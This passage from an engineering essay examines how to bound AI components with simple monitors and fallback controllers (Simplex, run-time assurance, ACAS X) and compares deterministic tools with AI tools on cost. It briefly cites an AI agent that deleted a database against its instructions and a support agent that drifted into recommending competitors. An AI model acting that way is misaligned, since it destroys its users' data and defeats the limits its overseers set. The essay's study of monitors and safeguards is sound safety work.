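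They offer a better defence of good practice, which is that it makes a faultless program more likely. Reviews and proofs aim to remove every fault, so they are evidence that a program may have none. If they make engineers 99% confident that a small program is faultless, the chance that a software fault will make it fail is at most 1%, however long it runs. 3,000 hours of testing without a failure would show only that the program fails less than once in 1,000 hours, which would allow up to 100 failures over 100,000 hours of service.

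The 99% is hard to justify. Littlewood and Strigini found little hard evidence of how well the recommended practices work, and called it "astonishing" that users of IEC 61508 could not agree on what compliance shows about a system's reliability. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that standards are unlikely to require engineers to measure software reliability because they can do so in only some cases. Engineers who only follow the standard may then miss chances to reduce risk where measurement was possible.

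The argument from perfection works for a short program with a clear specification. It is much weaker for a neural network, because training reduces errors but isn't guaranteed to eliminate them, and most networks make some mistakes even on their test data. Apart from any narrow properties that engineers can prove, the case for a network has to rest on its measured failure rate. Testing can usually show that this rate is below one in a few thousand, but not that it is below one in a billion. British nuclear regulators set a similar limit for conventional software in the early 1990s. Their draft guidance did not let a plant's designers assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, so designers who needed a lower rate had to achieve it with separate safety mechanisms.

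## Fixed limits around an AI component

Engineers can confine an AI component the way British nuclear designers confined software they could not prove reliable enough, by letting it do the ordinary work and adding a simpler mechanism that steps in before anything dangerous happens. Engineers then have to show that the simpler mechanism works when the AI component fails, which is much easier than showing that the AI component almost never fails.

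### The Simplex architecture

Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, set out the idea in a 2001 article, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates it with sorting. Suppose programmers have proved that a slow sorting program is correct but can't prove it for a much faster one. They can let the fast program rearrange a list, but not add, delete or change any items, and then check in one pass that the result is in order. If it isn't, or if the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the final answer is always correct, whatever is wrong with the fast program.

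Commands to an aircraft or a chemical plant are harder to check, because often nobody can tell whether a command is the right one. Sha's solution is to check only whether the system would still be in a safe position afterwards. His design, called the Simplex architecture, works like this:

1. A capable but unproven controller normally runs the system. It could be a neural network or a person.
2. A simple controller stands by. It may be slow or wasteful, but engineers have shown that it keeps the system safe.
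3. Engineers work out the *recoverable states*, from which the simple controller can keep the system within its limits from then on.
4. A monitor predicts where each command from the capable controller would lead. If the result is a recoverable state, the command goes through. Otherwise the simple controller takes over.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) explains why this is enough. The system starts in a recoverable state. Every command that the monitor accepts leads to another recoverable state, and whenever it rejects one, the simple controller keeps the system in a recoverable state. So the system always stays recoverable, whatever the capable controller does. The argument doesn't depend on how the capable controller works, so a company can retrain or replace an AI controller without repeating the proof.

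Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777, which has complex normal flight control software and a secondary controller that uses control laws Boeing developed for the 747. Those laws had been in service for more than 25 years. The normal controller is supposed to keep the aircraft where the older laws could still fly it safely. This differs from having three teams each write a version of a program and taking a vote. Sha's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, according to lecture slides by Foo, argues that reliability comes from having a simple and reliable core, and that diversity alone may make a system better or worse.

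### Why the switch has to come early

A system can be within its limits but already unable to avoid breaking them. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall, travelling at 100 miles per hour, which hasn't hit the wall but can't stop in time. If the brakes can slow the car by *a* metres per second every second, a car moving at *v* metres per second needs *v*²/(2*a*) metres to stop. With *a* = 8, that is about 125 metres at 100 miles per hour, so the monitor has to act at least that far from the wall.

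The same is true of a tank. Suppose a tank overflows at 10 metres and the liquid rises 2 centimetres a minute when the inlet valve is fully open. The valve takes ten minutes to close, and the flow falls steadily as it does, so the level rises another 10 centimetres after the valve starts to move. If the monitor reads the level once a minute, the level can also rise 2 centimetres before the monitor reacts. The highest safe level for the switch is

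$$h_{\text{switch}} = h_{\text{max}} - r\left(d + \frac{c}{2}\right) = 10 - 0.02\left(1 + \frac{10}{2}\right) = 9.88 \text{ metres,}$$

where *r* is the rate of rise, *d* is the delay and *c* is the closing time. A monitor that waited until the tank was full would cause the overflow it was meant to prevent.

The safe level also depends on the flow. At 9.95 metres with the valve fully open, the tank will overflow whatever anyone does, but if the valve is already half closed, the liquid will rise only another 3.5 centimetres and stay in the tank. The monitor therefore needs readings of both the level and the valve's position, or else it must switch at 9.88 metres every time to cover the worst case.

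These figures are only as accurate as the model behind them. If the valve cut most of the flow in its last minute of travel, the level could rise by nearly 20 centimetres while the valve closed. Engineers add a margin for such errors. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common method, shrinking the set of recoverable states by the furthest the system could move between two checks.

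An engineer can work out the recoverable states of a tank on paper, but this is much harder for systems with many interacting parts. For those systems, designers can calculate a smaller set of states that they know is safe, which makes the monitor step in more often than necessary. Or the monitor can simulate the simple controller's response before accepting each command, which takes computing time and depends on an accurate forecast. Engineers are still working on this problem, and *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) treats the description of the recoverable states as the main constraint on switching safely.

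Designers also have to decide when to return control to the AI controller. If they return it as soon as the tank is safe, the AI controller may push the level straight back to the limit, and control will keep switching between the two controllers. Engineers call this chattering, and it can wear out valves. Designers can reduce it by returning control only at a clearly lower level, as with the alarms that sound at one level and clear at another. They can also leave the simple controller in charge until a person has looked at the problem.

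### Run-time assurance in aircraft

Aviation engineers call this approach run-time assurance, because the protection works while the aircraft is flying and doesn't depend only on checks made during development. In May 2016, an American F-16 student pilot passed out during a hard turn over Arizona. The aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. According to Hobbs and colleagues, a system called Auto GCAS then rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

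Auto GCAS continuously predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it began that manoeuvre now, and performs the manoeuvre when the path comes too close to the terrain. In Simplex terms, the pilot is the capable but unproven controller, and the roll and pull-up is the simple one.

The standards body ASTM has turned the approach into a design practice, mainly for drones. Its *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269, 2021) covers functions that developers cannot approve in the usual way, including machine learning. Designers must set an outer boundary at the limits of safe operation, like the 10 metres in the tank example, and an inner boundary that triggers the recovery, like the 9.88 metres. They must allow for every delay, from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery.

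Designers must also work out the system's coverage, which ASTM defines as the conditions in which a monitor can detect the problem *and* a recovery function can deal with it. Suppose an AI system lands delivery drones, and its monitor can detect a drone leaving its permitted area but not a child running onto the landing spot. The designers would have to add a way of detecting people, or forbid landings where people might be. *ASTM F3269*, an account by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, who worked on the revision, gives the general rule that designers must close any gap in coverage or disallow operation in those conditions.

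Run-time assurance still requires aviation's certification work, but moves it to smaller and more explicit programs. According to Nagarajan and colleagues, if a failure of the AI function could be catastrophic, the monitor, switch and recovery function all have to meet the standard for catastrophic failures. ASTM also warns designers not to use these protections to make up for a badly designed AI function.

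### Safety functions in plants

Industrial plants have long used a similar arrangement, with an ordinary control system to keep the process running and a separate safety function to shut it down. Unlike the simple controller in Simplex, the safety function is usually not designed to keep production going. A company can give an AI system some of the ordinary control and leave the safety function unchanged.

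The safety function should have its own sensor and valve. If it shared a gauge with the AI controller, both could fail together, as the three alarms at Buncefield did. The controller would keep filling the tank because of a false reading, and the safety function would not stop it because it relied on the same reading.

Even a separate safety function can respond only to hazards it can sense. Suppose an AI controller creates *D* dangerous situations a year, the shutdown function can't sense a share *u* of them, and it fails on a share *p* of those it can sense. The expected number of accidents a year is

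$$D\,[(1-u)\,p + u].$$

If a plant has one dangerous situation a year and its shutdown function fails once in 100 demands, the plant averages one accident every 100 years, provided the function can sense every dangerous situation. If the function can't sense 10% of them, the accident rate is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 = 0.109 a year, or about one every nine years.

| Failures when the hazard is sensed | Hazards it cannot sense | Expected time between accidents |
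|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | None | 100 years |
| 1 in 100 | 10% | 9.2 years |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 9.9 years |
| 1 in 100 | 1% | 50 years |

Making the shutdown function ten times more reliable adds less than a year, while reducing the share of hazards it can't sense from 10% to 1% adds about 41 years. The calculation assumes every unsensed hazard causes an accident, which is pessimistic because an operator might notice some of them.

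The AI controller's quality still matters. If it created a dangerous situation only once in ten years, each of the times in the table would be ten times longer. The same formula would apply to a deterministic replacement, which would improve safety to the extent that it created fewer dangerous situations.

### AI control of cooling and chemical plants

Google began using AI to recommend settings for its data-centre cooling in 2016. Operators found that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort, so Google let the AI system control the cooling directly. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes how it works. Every five minutes, neural networks use readings from thousands of sensors to predict how possible actions would affect energy use, and the system picks the actions that should use the least.

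Google's AI system checks its chosen actions against safety constraints set by the operators. The data centre's local control system then checks them against its own constraints before carrying them out. If the AI breaks a constraint, control passes automatically to a neutral state, and operators can return to the old rules at any time. Google also confined the AI to a narrower operating range than it could have used, giving up some savings for safety.

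The company reported a 12% improvement in cooling efficiency at launch, rising to about 30% after nine months. These figures compare the system with past performance, so other changes at the data centres could have contributed.

A later trial made a better comparison. In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Mankowitz, 2022), researchers from DeepMind, Google and the equipment maker Trane tested an AI controller on cooling plants at two sites. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that the AI controller used 9% less energy than Trane's rule-based controller on a university campus and 13% less in a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. It kept within the comfort limits about as often as the rule-based one. The survey cautions that these were two field experiments, not a lasting, widespread deployment.

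The best-documented case in a chemical plant involves a distillation column in Yokkaichi, Japan, which separates an ingredient of synthetic rubber from liquids with similar boiling points. Its operators had to adjust two valves by hand because conventional controllers could not compensate for rain and changes in temperature. An AI system from the control company Yokogawa operated the valves for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. Yokogawa (2022) and its customer JSR reported that all of the product met the required standard and that people essentially only had to monitor the system.

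The AI learned on a simulator of the plant in about 30 trials, according to *Full-Scale Distillation Control Project Demonstrates Process Autonomy Using Artificial Intelligence*, a Chemical Processing article by a Yokogawa vice president. The companies compared its choices with past records and live data, and operators entered its suggested valve settings by hand before it took direct control. The plant kept its emergency shutoff, its fire protection systems and its interlocks, which block an action unless set conditions are met. The companies also planned what staff would do if the AI malfunctioned.

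The AI resumed operation after a maintenance shutdown and ran for almost a year. Yokogawa (2023) then announced that the plant's new owner, ENEOS Materials, had formally adopted it. Steam use and the associated carbon dioxide emissions were 40% lower than under manual control. Yokogawa said the same AI model could stay in use after the shutdown, but its later customer story, *"A world's first" is now routine*, reports that a new, more stable version started in April 2022. The AI was still in routine use when that story appeared.

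Yokogawa (2025) announced in October that several AI controllers were running at the oil company Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. They control the process that removes acid gases using a chemical called amine. Cook (2025), in *Yokogawa Electric Deploys AI Solution at Aramco's Fadhili Gas Plant*, reports savings of 10% to 15% in amine and steam and about 5% in power. According to Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Aramco and Yokogawa announce major AI milestone*, here too Yokogawa connected the AI to the plant's existing control system so that it could rely on the safety functions already there.

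Nearly all of these figures come from companies that built, sold or bought the systems. The trials also show little about rare failures. By the 3/*n* rule, 840 hours without a dangerous failure would show only that such failures happen less often than about once every 280 hours (12 days). Even a year without one would be consistent with a rate of up to about three a year. The case for safety at Yokkaichi therefore depends on the interlocks and shutoff systems that were in place before the AI.

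At Yokkaichi, the plant's staff had already tried and failed to automate the valves conventionally, so removing the AI would mean going back to manual control. In the cooling trials, by contrast, a rule-based controller could do the job, and the AI saved roughly a tenth of the energy.

### Scripted steps around language models

Office software companies have started putting similar limits around language models. In 2025 and 2026, Salesforce, which sells AI agents to businesses, moved towards agents that follow scripted steps. Salesforce's *The "Intern" in the Machine* describes two products. Agent Graph sets out the path an agent should follow through a task, and Agent Script adds programmed controls. For example, a script can make a service agent look up a customer's membership and order history before doing anything else. The language model still interprets the request and writes the reply.

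Salesforce says it learned the need for this from its own agents. One was supposed to quiz sales staff about new products, but it drifted into minor technical details from long documents. Another, which answered customers' questions, began recommending competitors' software. After the company told it never to mention another company's product, it became useless to customers who wanted to connect Salesforce to software they already had. Salesforce replaced the rule with an instruction to act in the customer's best interest while remaining a Salesforce employee.

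The article is marketing for the products it describes. It says the quiz agent "worked beautifully" after the company added controls, but gives no error rates from before or after. It also claims that developing agents this way is six to ten times faster than traditional coding, without explaining how that was measured.

In the competitor example, too, the final rule is less deterministic than the original. The ban on naming other companies was easy to check, but it blocked good answers. Its replacement allows more of them but depends on the language model's judgement of whether a reply is in the customer's best interest, which no program can check.

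Limits that ordinary code enforces still apply when a language model ignores its written instructions. If the Replit agent's account had lacked permission to delete databases, the agent could not have deleted one, even though it ignored its instructions. A company can script the order of steps, restrict permissions and cap payments in code that the model cannot override.

Even those limits need careful design. A $200 cap on each refund won't stop an agent from wrongly paying $150 to 50 customers, at a cost of $7,500. A daily limit on the total would catch this, but it might also block valid refunds after a faulty product goes on sale.

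### Hazards that are hard to fence off

Fixed limits work best when a sensor or a recorded value shows how close the system is to danger, such as the level in a tank or the amount of a refund. There is no comparable measurement for a misleading contract summary, and a monitor that could reliably recognise one would have to interpret the contract about as well as the tool that wrote the summary. A company could use a second language model as the monitor, but it would then rely on another unproven component.

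Some actions also can't be undone. Once an agent has emailed a customer's records to the wrong person, no simple controller can get them back. The limit has to apply before the agent sends the message, by restricting who can receive it or requiring a person's approval.

Stopping can cause harm too. In *Physical AI Safety*, Gill-Lakhowal (2026) points out that interrupting a robot's action midway can create a new risk. A robot arm holding a heavy part may have to put it down before stopping. An office agent changing a customer's flight could lose its authorisation after cancelling the old booking but before making the new one. Gill-Lakhowal recommends that engineers define a safe way to end each action and test it by withdrawing permission at random moments.

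Separate limits can also conflict. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft about to both hit the ground and enter a forbidden area. A system that deals with the most urgent danger first might avoid the ground by flying into the forbidden area. Designing all the responses together could prevent this, but it takes longer and costs more.

A limit that acts on false data can itself cause an accident, as happened on Qantas Flight 72 and the 737 MAX. ASTM therefore requires designers to check all the data that reach the monitor, and Auto GCAS must not start a recovery if a system it depends on has failed.

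### Needless interventions and surprised operators

A cautious limit will sometimes interrupt an AI action that would have been safe. The German research institute Fraunhofer IKS tested this for Hitachi in 10,000 simulated scenarios in which a robot arm had to move a part while avoiding a person (*Sicherheitsarchitektur für KI-Komponenten in der Produktion*, 2026). Each protective measure made the robot safer, and all of them together worked best, but they also interrupted some tasks that the AI would have finished safely. The institute considered the resulting loss of productivity acceptable.

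Operators may switch off a safety system that intervenes when it isn't needed. One pilot told researchers studying Auto GCAS that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch it off. Its designers therefore ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above "prevent collisions". In a 1995 study of how long the system could wait before acting, pilots flew towards the ground at various angles and speeds and pulled up when they felt they had to. The designers concluded that a recovery would not annoy pilots if it began with less than 1.5 seconds to spare. Pilots can choose a setting with smaller margins for low flying, or turn the system off.

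A switch between controllers is a change of mode, so it can cause an automation surprise. Auto GCAS reduces this risk by always using a manoeuvre that pilots know from training and by signalling to them when it starts and ends. Google made its cooling system switch back from AI control gradually, to avoid sudden jumps.

The AI can surprise its operators even when no limit is involved. During the 35 days at Yokkaichi, operators phoned a colleague several times to ask whether they should stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. They have since become comfortable with it, according to Yokogawa's customer story. Their comfort may be justified, but the complacency experiments suggest they will also check the AI less.

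The plant's staff said that if something went wrong they could simply stop the AI and go back to normal control. But for these two valves, normal control presumably means operating them by hand, since the conventional controllers could not manage them. As Bainbridge warned, the people who have to take over may have had little recent practice.

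## Using AI to build a deterministic tool

An AI component needs limits and supervision for as long as it is in use. Engineers can avoid this by using AI, or another probabilistic method, only to build the tool. The result is a fixed table, rule set or program that they can inspect and test before anyone relies on it. In airborne collision avoidance, a well-documented case, a computer-calculated table is starting to replace rules written by people.

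### The rules in TCAS II

After mid-air collisions over San Diego in 1978 and Cerritos, California, in 1986, the US required large airliners to carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, now called TCAS II. It locates nearby aircraft through their radio transponders and, if a collision looks likely, instructs the pilots to climb, descend or level off. Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, describe its main steps:

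1. It assumes that both aircraft will keep their present speed and direction, and calculates when they will be closest and how far apart.
2. If the time and distance are both below set limits, it projects a climb and a descent, each starting after a five-second delay for the pilot to react. It chooses whichever gives more vertical separation.
3. It then picks the mildest instruction in that direction that gives enough separation.

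If both aircraft have TCAS, the two units exchange messages so that one crew climbs and the other descends. Simulations suggest that TCAS cuts the risk of collision by a factor of about 8 when one aircraft has it, and about 62 when both have it and both crews follow its instructions.

On 1 July 2002, a Tupolev 154 and a Boeing 757 were converging over Überlingen, in southern Germany. TCAS instructed the Tupolev's crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend. The controller, who did not know about these instructions, told the Tupolev's crew to descend, and they obeyed him. Both aircraft descended and collided, killing 71 people, according to the *ACAS Guide* (2025) from EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation. Learmount, an aviation journalist, reports that investigators found both TCAS units were working and had given compatible instructions at the same time.

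TCAS can reverse an instruction that isn't working. But version 7.0, which both aircraft carried, did not do so when two converging aircraft stayed within 100 feet of each other's height, which can happen when both are descending. If it had told the Boeing's crew to climb instead, the aircraft would have missed each other, according to *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012). German investigators, quoted by FlightGlobal, noted that the only procedure TCAS provided for was to follow the instruction. Its logic was therefore weakest when one crew did not follow it.

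There had been warnings. In January 2001, a similar conflict between instructions from a controller and TCAS nearly caused two airliners carrying 677 people to collide near Yaizu, Japan. EUROCONTROL's *SIR Final Report* (2004) shows that in mid-2000 analysts were already estimating how often reversals would occur.

Version 7.1 corrected the flaw by detecting this kind of vertical chase. It reverses the instruction if at least ten seconds have passed since the first one and at least four remain before the aircraft are closest. The standard for version 7.1 came out in 2008, and according to FlightGlobal it became mandatory in Europe in 2015, 13 years after the collision. EUROCONTROL counted eight more cases of the flaw over Europe in the five years after the collision. The FAA still permits version 7.0 in American airspace.

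Engineers could reproduce this fault and write a rule to fix it, as with other deterministic faults. But Katz and colleagues explain that changing one TCAS rule or threshold can affect collision risk and the number of alerts in ways that are hard to predict, so even small changes need extensive analysis.

### How ACAS X calculates its advice

The FAA funded a replacement, ACAS X, whose airliner version is ACAS Xa. Its designers modeled how aircraft and pilots behave, assigned a penalty to each bad outcome, and had a computer find the advice with the lowest expected penalty for every situation, rather than writing rules for when to climb or descend.

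For vertical advice, a situation, or *state*, consists of the difference in height, the vertical speed of each aircraft, the previous advice and the time left until the aircraft are too close horizontally. In the model, the other aircraft changes its vertical speed at random, and the pilot responds after a varying delay. A near-collision carries a very large penalty, while giving, strengthening or reversing an instruction each carries a small one.

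The computer starts at the moment when the aircraft would meet and works backwards, using a method called dynamic programming. For each state *s*, it calculates

$$J(s) = \min_a \left[\, c(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, J(s') \right]$$

Here *a* is a possible piece of advice (or no advice), *c* is its immediate cost, and *P* is the probability that it leads to the next state *s′*. *J* is the lowest average cost the system can achieve from that state onwards.

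Suppose that a collision has a penalty of 1,000 and an instruction has a penalty of 1. One step before the aircraft pass each other, they might be in a dangerous position, where the chance of collision is 20% with no instruction and 1% if the pilot climbs. The average penalty is 200 for giving no instruction and 1 + 10 = 11 for "climb", so the computer stores "climb" and a penalty of 11 for that position. In a safe position, the chance of collision is only 0.05%, so giving no instruction has an average penalty of 0.5, which is lower than that of any instruction.

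One step earlier, suppose the aircraft have a 5% chance of drifting into the dangerous position and a 95% chance of reaching the safe one. The expected penalty for waiting is 0.05 × 11 + 0.95 × 0.5, or about 1.03. The penalty for an immediate instruction that guaranteed the safe position would be 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, so waiting is better. If the chance of drifting into danger were 10%, the expected penalty for waiting would be 1.55, and the computer would store the instruction instead.

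The real calculation can involve 10 million states, but in 2012 it took about ten minutes on a desktop computer and produced a table of about 300 megabytes. In flight, the system estimates the probability of each nearby state once a second, allowing for sensor errors. It weights the stored costs by those probabilities and gives the advice with the lowest average cost. The system is both probabilistic and deterministic because it calculates with probabilities but makes no random draws.

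Whether to call this AI is partly a matter of taste. Bianco calls it AI in *ACAS X Is Already in the Cockpit* and writes that the versions on aircraft use neural networks to compress the table, but Katz and colleagues describe such networks only as research. The basic method dates from the 1950s and does not learn from examples, although the designers fitted the models they used for testing to months of radar recordings.

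### Simulated results and present status

In the 2012 simulations, a prototype of ACAS X reduced collision risk by 47% compared with TCAS and gave 40% fewer alerts. (Kochenderfer and colleagues also give a safety improvement of 54%, but the risk figures they print work out at 46%.)

EUROCONTROL's *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022) compared a much later version with TCAS 7.1, which already had the new reversal rule:

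| Measure | ACAS Xa compared with TCAS 7.1 |
|---|---|
| Collision risk when pilots follow instructions | 16% to 24% lower |
| Collision risk when one of two pilots does not | About 47% lower |
| Collision risk in cases like Überlingen | About 70% lower |
| Number of instructions to pilots | About 60% lower |
| Collision risk between 5,000 and 13,500 feet when both aircraft have a system and pilots obey | 12% to 30% higher |

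The increase in the last row is small in absolute terms because both systems work very well in those encounters. The largest gains came when a pilot disobeyed, which is where the hand-written rules had failed.

Before airlines could use the system, engineers spent 15 months repeatedly simulating and adjusting it. They flew 279 scripted encounters, then tested it in ordinary operations across the US for nine months, which exposed further problems with its traffic alerts. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) describes how researchers also used machine learning to search for the most likely ways a prototype could fail. AI can help test a deterministic tool as well as build it.

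The table can still surprise people. An engineer can look up the advice for any state, but nobody can read millions of entries as they would read a rule. Many engineers who had worked on TCAS for years were surprised that when two level aircraft are at nearly the same height, the best choice may be to wait and see which ends up higher. EUROCONTROL found that ACAS Xa gave instructions in 85% of very close encounters, compared with 97% for TCAS, and recommended training pilots for this.

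RTCA accepted the standard in September 2018. Since March 2025, European rules have let airlines use either ACAS Xa or TCAS 7.1, and the FAA also permits ACAS Xa. How widely airlines use ACAS Xa is less clear. Bianco writes that it has flown on commercial aircraft for years, but the House Armed Services Committee's *alert act section by section*, a summary of a 2026 US bill, still refers to an "anticipated certification deadline".

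### When the model is wrong

The 2012 prototype gave 38% more alerts than TCAS when aircraft were approaching parallel runways. The designers had left these approaches out of the model because they are rarely dangerous. The computer's calculation was correct for that model, but the model didn't account for aircraft normally flying close together on these approaches.

Assumptions about people matter as much. An early version assumed that every pilot responds in the same way. Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer warn in *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models* that safety can suffer when real pilots respond differently. In a simplified example with a fixed five-second delay, the table gives no advice in the last five seconds because the modeled pilot could not act in time, though a real pilot might. The designers therefore gave the model a range of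 delays.

Simulation has the same weakness. EUROCONTROL's encounters represented about 30 billion flight hours, ten times what a test of aviation's one-in-a-billion limit would need. But a computer generated them from a statistical model based on about 12 million hours of radar data, and simulating more hours could not correct an error in that model. Generated and recorded encounters gave opposite results on one measure, the number of height changes of over 300 feet. ACAS Xa caused 39% more of these than TCAS did when EUROCONTROL replayed recorded encounters, but fewer in the generated ones. EUROCONTROL gave more weight to the recordings.

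### Programs written by language models

An office can take the same approach with a language model by showing it some example invoices and asking it to write a program that extracts the supplier, date and total. If the program works, it handles later invoices deterministically, without the model.

Simran Arora and colleagues at Stanford University compared these options in 2023, using a system called Evaporate to extract facts from large collections of documents. A program written by the model was much cheaper than having the model read each document, but far less accurate. The researchers then had the model write many programs and combined the programs' answers. This was more accurate than direct reading, and the model processed about 110 times less text, on average, over collections of 10,000 documents. Today's models would probably be better at both reading documents and writing programs,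 so the gap in accuracy may have changed.

Inconsistency matters less when a model writes a program than when it does the work itself. An agent that handles refunds has to get each one right, but an office that has a model write a refund program needs only one that works. If the model writes a correct program on 60% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, five attempts will produce at least one correct program 99% of the time, though the office still has to identify a correct one.

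Ordinary tests are not always enough for that. BaxBench, a benchmark published in February 2025, tested models on writing the server side of web applications. The best model, OpenAI's o1, produced working programs for 62% of the tasks. On average, the researchers could successfully attack about half of the programs that worked. Newer models program much better but still struggle with hard tasks, as the 2026 tests by Vrdoljak and colleagues showed.

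Any fault left in a deterministic tool is systematic. If the invoice program misreads dates written in the American order, it will misread all of them until somebody notices. An erratic model might have misread only a few, but the program's error is easier to find and correct.

### Code with machine-checked proofs

A language model can also write a proof that its program meets a formal specification, which is a mathematical statement of what the program must do. A separate, deterministic program called a proof checker then accepts or rejects the proof. The office uses only a program whose proof has passed, so it can tolerate frequent failures by the model.

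Verina, a benchmark from May 2025, tested each part of this work on 189 programming tasks in Lean, a language for writing programs and proofs. With one attempt per task, the best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, wrote correct code 61.4% of the time and a sound and complete specification 51.0% of the time, but it completed only 3.6% of the proofs.

Sergiu Bursuc, Max Tegmark and colleagues published a larger benchmark in September 2025. Models had to write a program from a specification and prove that the program met it. They succeeded on 82% of tasks in Dafny, a language whose tools fill in much of the proof automatically, 44% in Verus, which checks programs written in Rust, and 27% in Lean. The tasks differed between languages, so the gaps don't come only from the languages. On an older Dafny test, in which models only add proof hints to an existing program, the best result had risen from 68% to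 96% in about a year. Models have become much better at formal proof since then, so these figures understate what they can do now.

Even with better proofs, the specification can still be wrong. A program proved never to refund more than the price of an order might still refuse every refund. An office could add a rule to the specification that orders less than thirty days old get a full refund. A proof can't settle whether the thirty days start when the customer orders or when the parcel arrives, so the office would still have to decide that.

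Proofs also depend on assumptions about everything outside the program. In 2017, Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined three systems for coordinating several computers, all with machine-checked proofs. They found 16 bugs, including some that crashed servers or returned wrong results. False assumptions behind the proofs caused the bugs, mostly where proved code met unproved code. Three systems are too few to give a general failure rate, but the findings show that a buyer of "proved" software should check those boundaries first.

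The specification for ACAS X includes how heavily to weigh needless alerts against collisions. People have to decide how many needless alerts are worth accepting to prevent one collision, and regulators, manufacturers and pilots' associations all have a say. People also decide which aircraft the system covers. Katz and colleagues report that TCAS performed as intended when a regional jet and an army helicopter collided over Washington in January 2025, and they argue that the accident shows the need for a version of ACAS X for helicopters.

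### Who maintains the tool

A fixed tool does not adapt when conditions change. If a supplier redesigns its invoices, a generated program may read the delivery charge as the total. A language model reading each invoice would probably handle the new layout.

Aviation has organisations that catch such changes. Every time TCAS or ACAS X instructs a pilot, it broadcasts a report, which agencies collect to look for problems. EUROCONTROL based its simulations mainly on traffic from 2015 and 2016 and did not model future operations, so it recommended monitoring ACAS Xa in service. EUROCAE's *ED-256 Ch. 1* announces a revision of the standard to correct problems found when manufacturers first built the system. Replacing the table is simpler than rewriting TCAS rules, because manufacturers can load a new one without changing the code around it. But engineers still have to repeat the simulations, since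 a new table could give different advice in any state.

An office that generates a program in an afternoon may have nobody to do this work. It can at least have the program reject invoices whose items don't add up to the total and send them to a clerk. If rejections rise, somebody can ask a language model for a new version. That person will need the original specification, and past invoices with known answers to test the result.

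## Comparing the costs of the two kinds of tool

An office with a working invoice program still has to decide whether to use it instead of an AI tool. Comparing error rates isn't enough, because the program leaves some invoices to clerks and somebody has to review the AI tool's work. The office can compare the two by total cost per invoice, including the cost of errors and staff time.

### A cost for each case

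Suppose an AI tool handles every invoice and a clerk reviews each result. The average cost of an invoice is

$$v + p\,d\,r + p\,(1-d)\,L.$$

The alternative is a deterministic program that handles the invoices its rules cover and passes the rest to clerks. Its average cost is

$$c\,q\,L + (1-c)(m + h\,L).$$

The figures below are invented, but an office could replace them with its own.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
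|---|---|---|
| *v* | Cost of reviewing one AI result | $1 |
| *p* | AI tool's error rate | 2% |
| *d* | Share of those errors the reviewer catches | 60% |
| *r* | Cost of repairing a caught error | $5 |
| *L* | Loss from a missed error | $1,000 |
| *c* | Program's coverage | 80% |
| *q* | Program's error rate on invoices it covers | 0.1% |
| *m* | Cost of handling an invoice by hand | $20 |
| *h* | Clerks' error rate when they do so | 1% |

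The AI tool costs $9.06 per invoice ($1 + $0.06 + $8), and the program costs $6.80 ($0.80 + $6.00). Clerks working without either tool would cost $30, including the cost of their mistakes.

Missed errors account for $8 of the AI tool's $9.06 cost, and invoices the program can't handle account for $6 of the program's $6.80. The office should therefore try to lower the AI tool's cost by reducing its errors or catching more of them, and the program's cost by extending its rules to more invoices.

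Nobody reviews the program's output in this comparison, because a review would cost $1 and, at an error rate of 0.1%, prevent only about 60 cents of losses.

### Coverage, stakes and human error

If the program covered only half of the invoices, its average cost would rise to $15.50 per invoice and the AI tool would be much cheaper. The program's cost depends mostly on coverage, because a covered invoice costs $1 on average and an uncovered one costs $30. With the other figures unchanged, the program needs to cover about 72% of invoices to match the AI tool's cost.

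How much of the work a deterministic tool can handle depends on how much of it somebody can write down. Karpathy's *Verifiability* argues that hand-written software easily automates what people can specify, while neural networks easily automate what people can verify. It is easy to specify how to calculate an invoice total, but usually not when a customer's complaint deserves an exception.

The program also has to detect which invoices it doesn't cover. If it accepted one in a hundred of them and processed those incorrectly, its average cost would rise from $6.80 to about $8.74.

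The program's advantage also depends on how much a missed error costs. If that were $100 instead of $1,000, the AI tool would cost $1.86 and the program $4.28, mostly in clerks' wages. The two tools cost the same when a missed error costs about $565.

Leaving out clerks' mistakes would understate the program's cost as $4.80 instead of $6.80. If clerks got more than about 2.1% of the difficult invoices wrong, the AI tool would be cheaper. Human error rates on hard work can be far higher than that. In an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, described in *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), consultants working without AI got a business problem right only 84.5% of the time.

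That doesn't mean AI would have done better. The researchers deliberately chose a problem that GPT-4 handled badly, and consultants who used it finished 7 to 12 minutes sooner but were right only 60% to 71% of the time. Lijo calculates that using the AI was worthwhile only if someone could catch and undo a wrong answer for less than about 48 minutes of a consultant's time, which is longer than the whole task took without AI.

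### How much checking is enough

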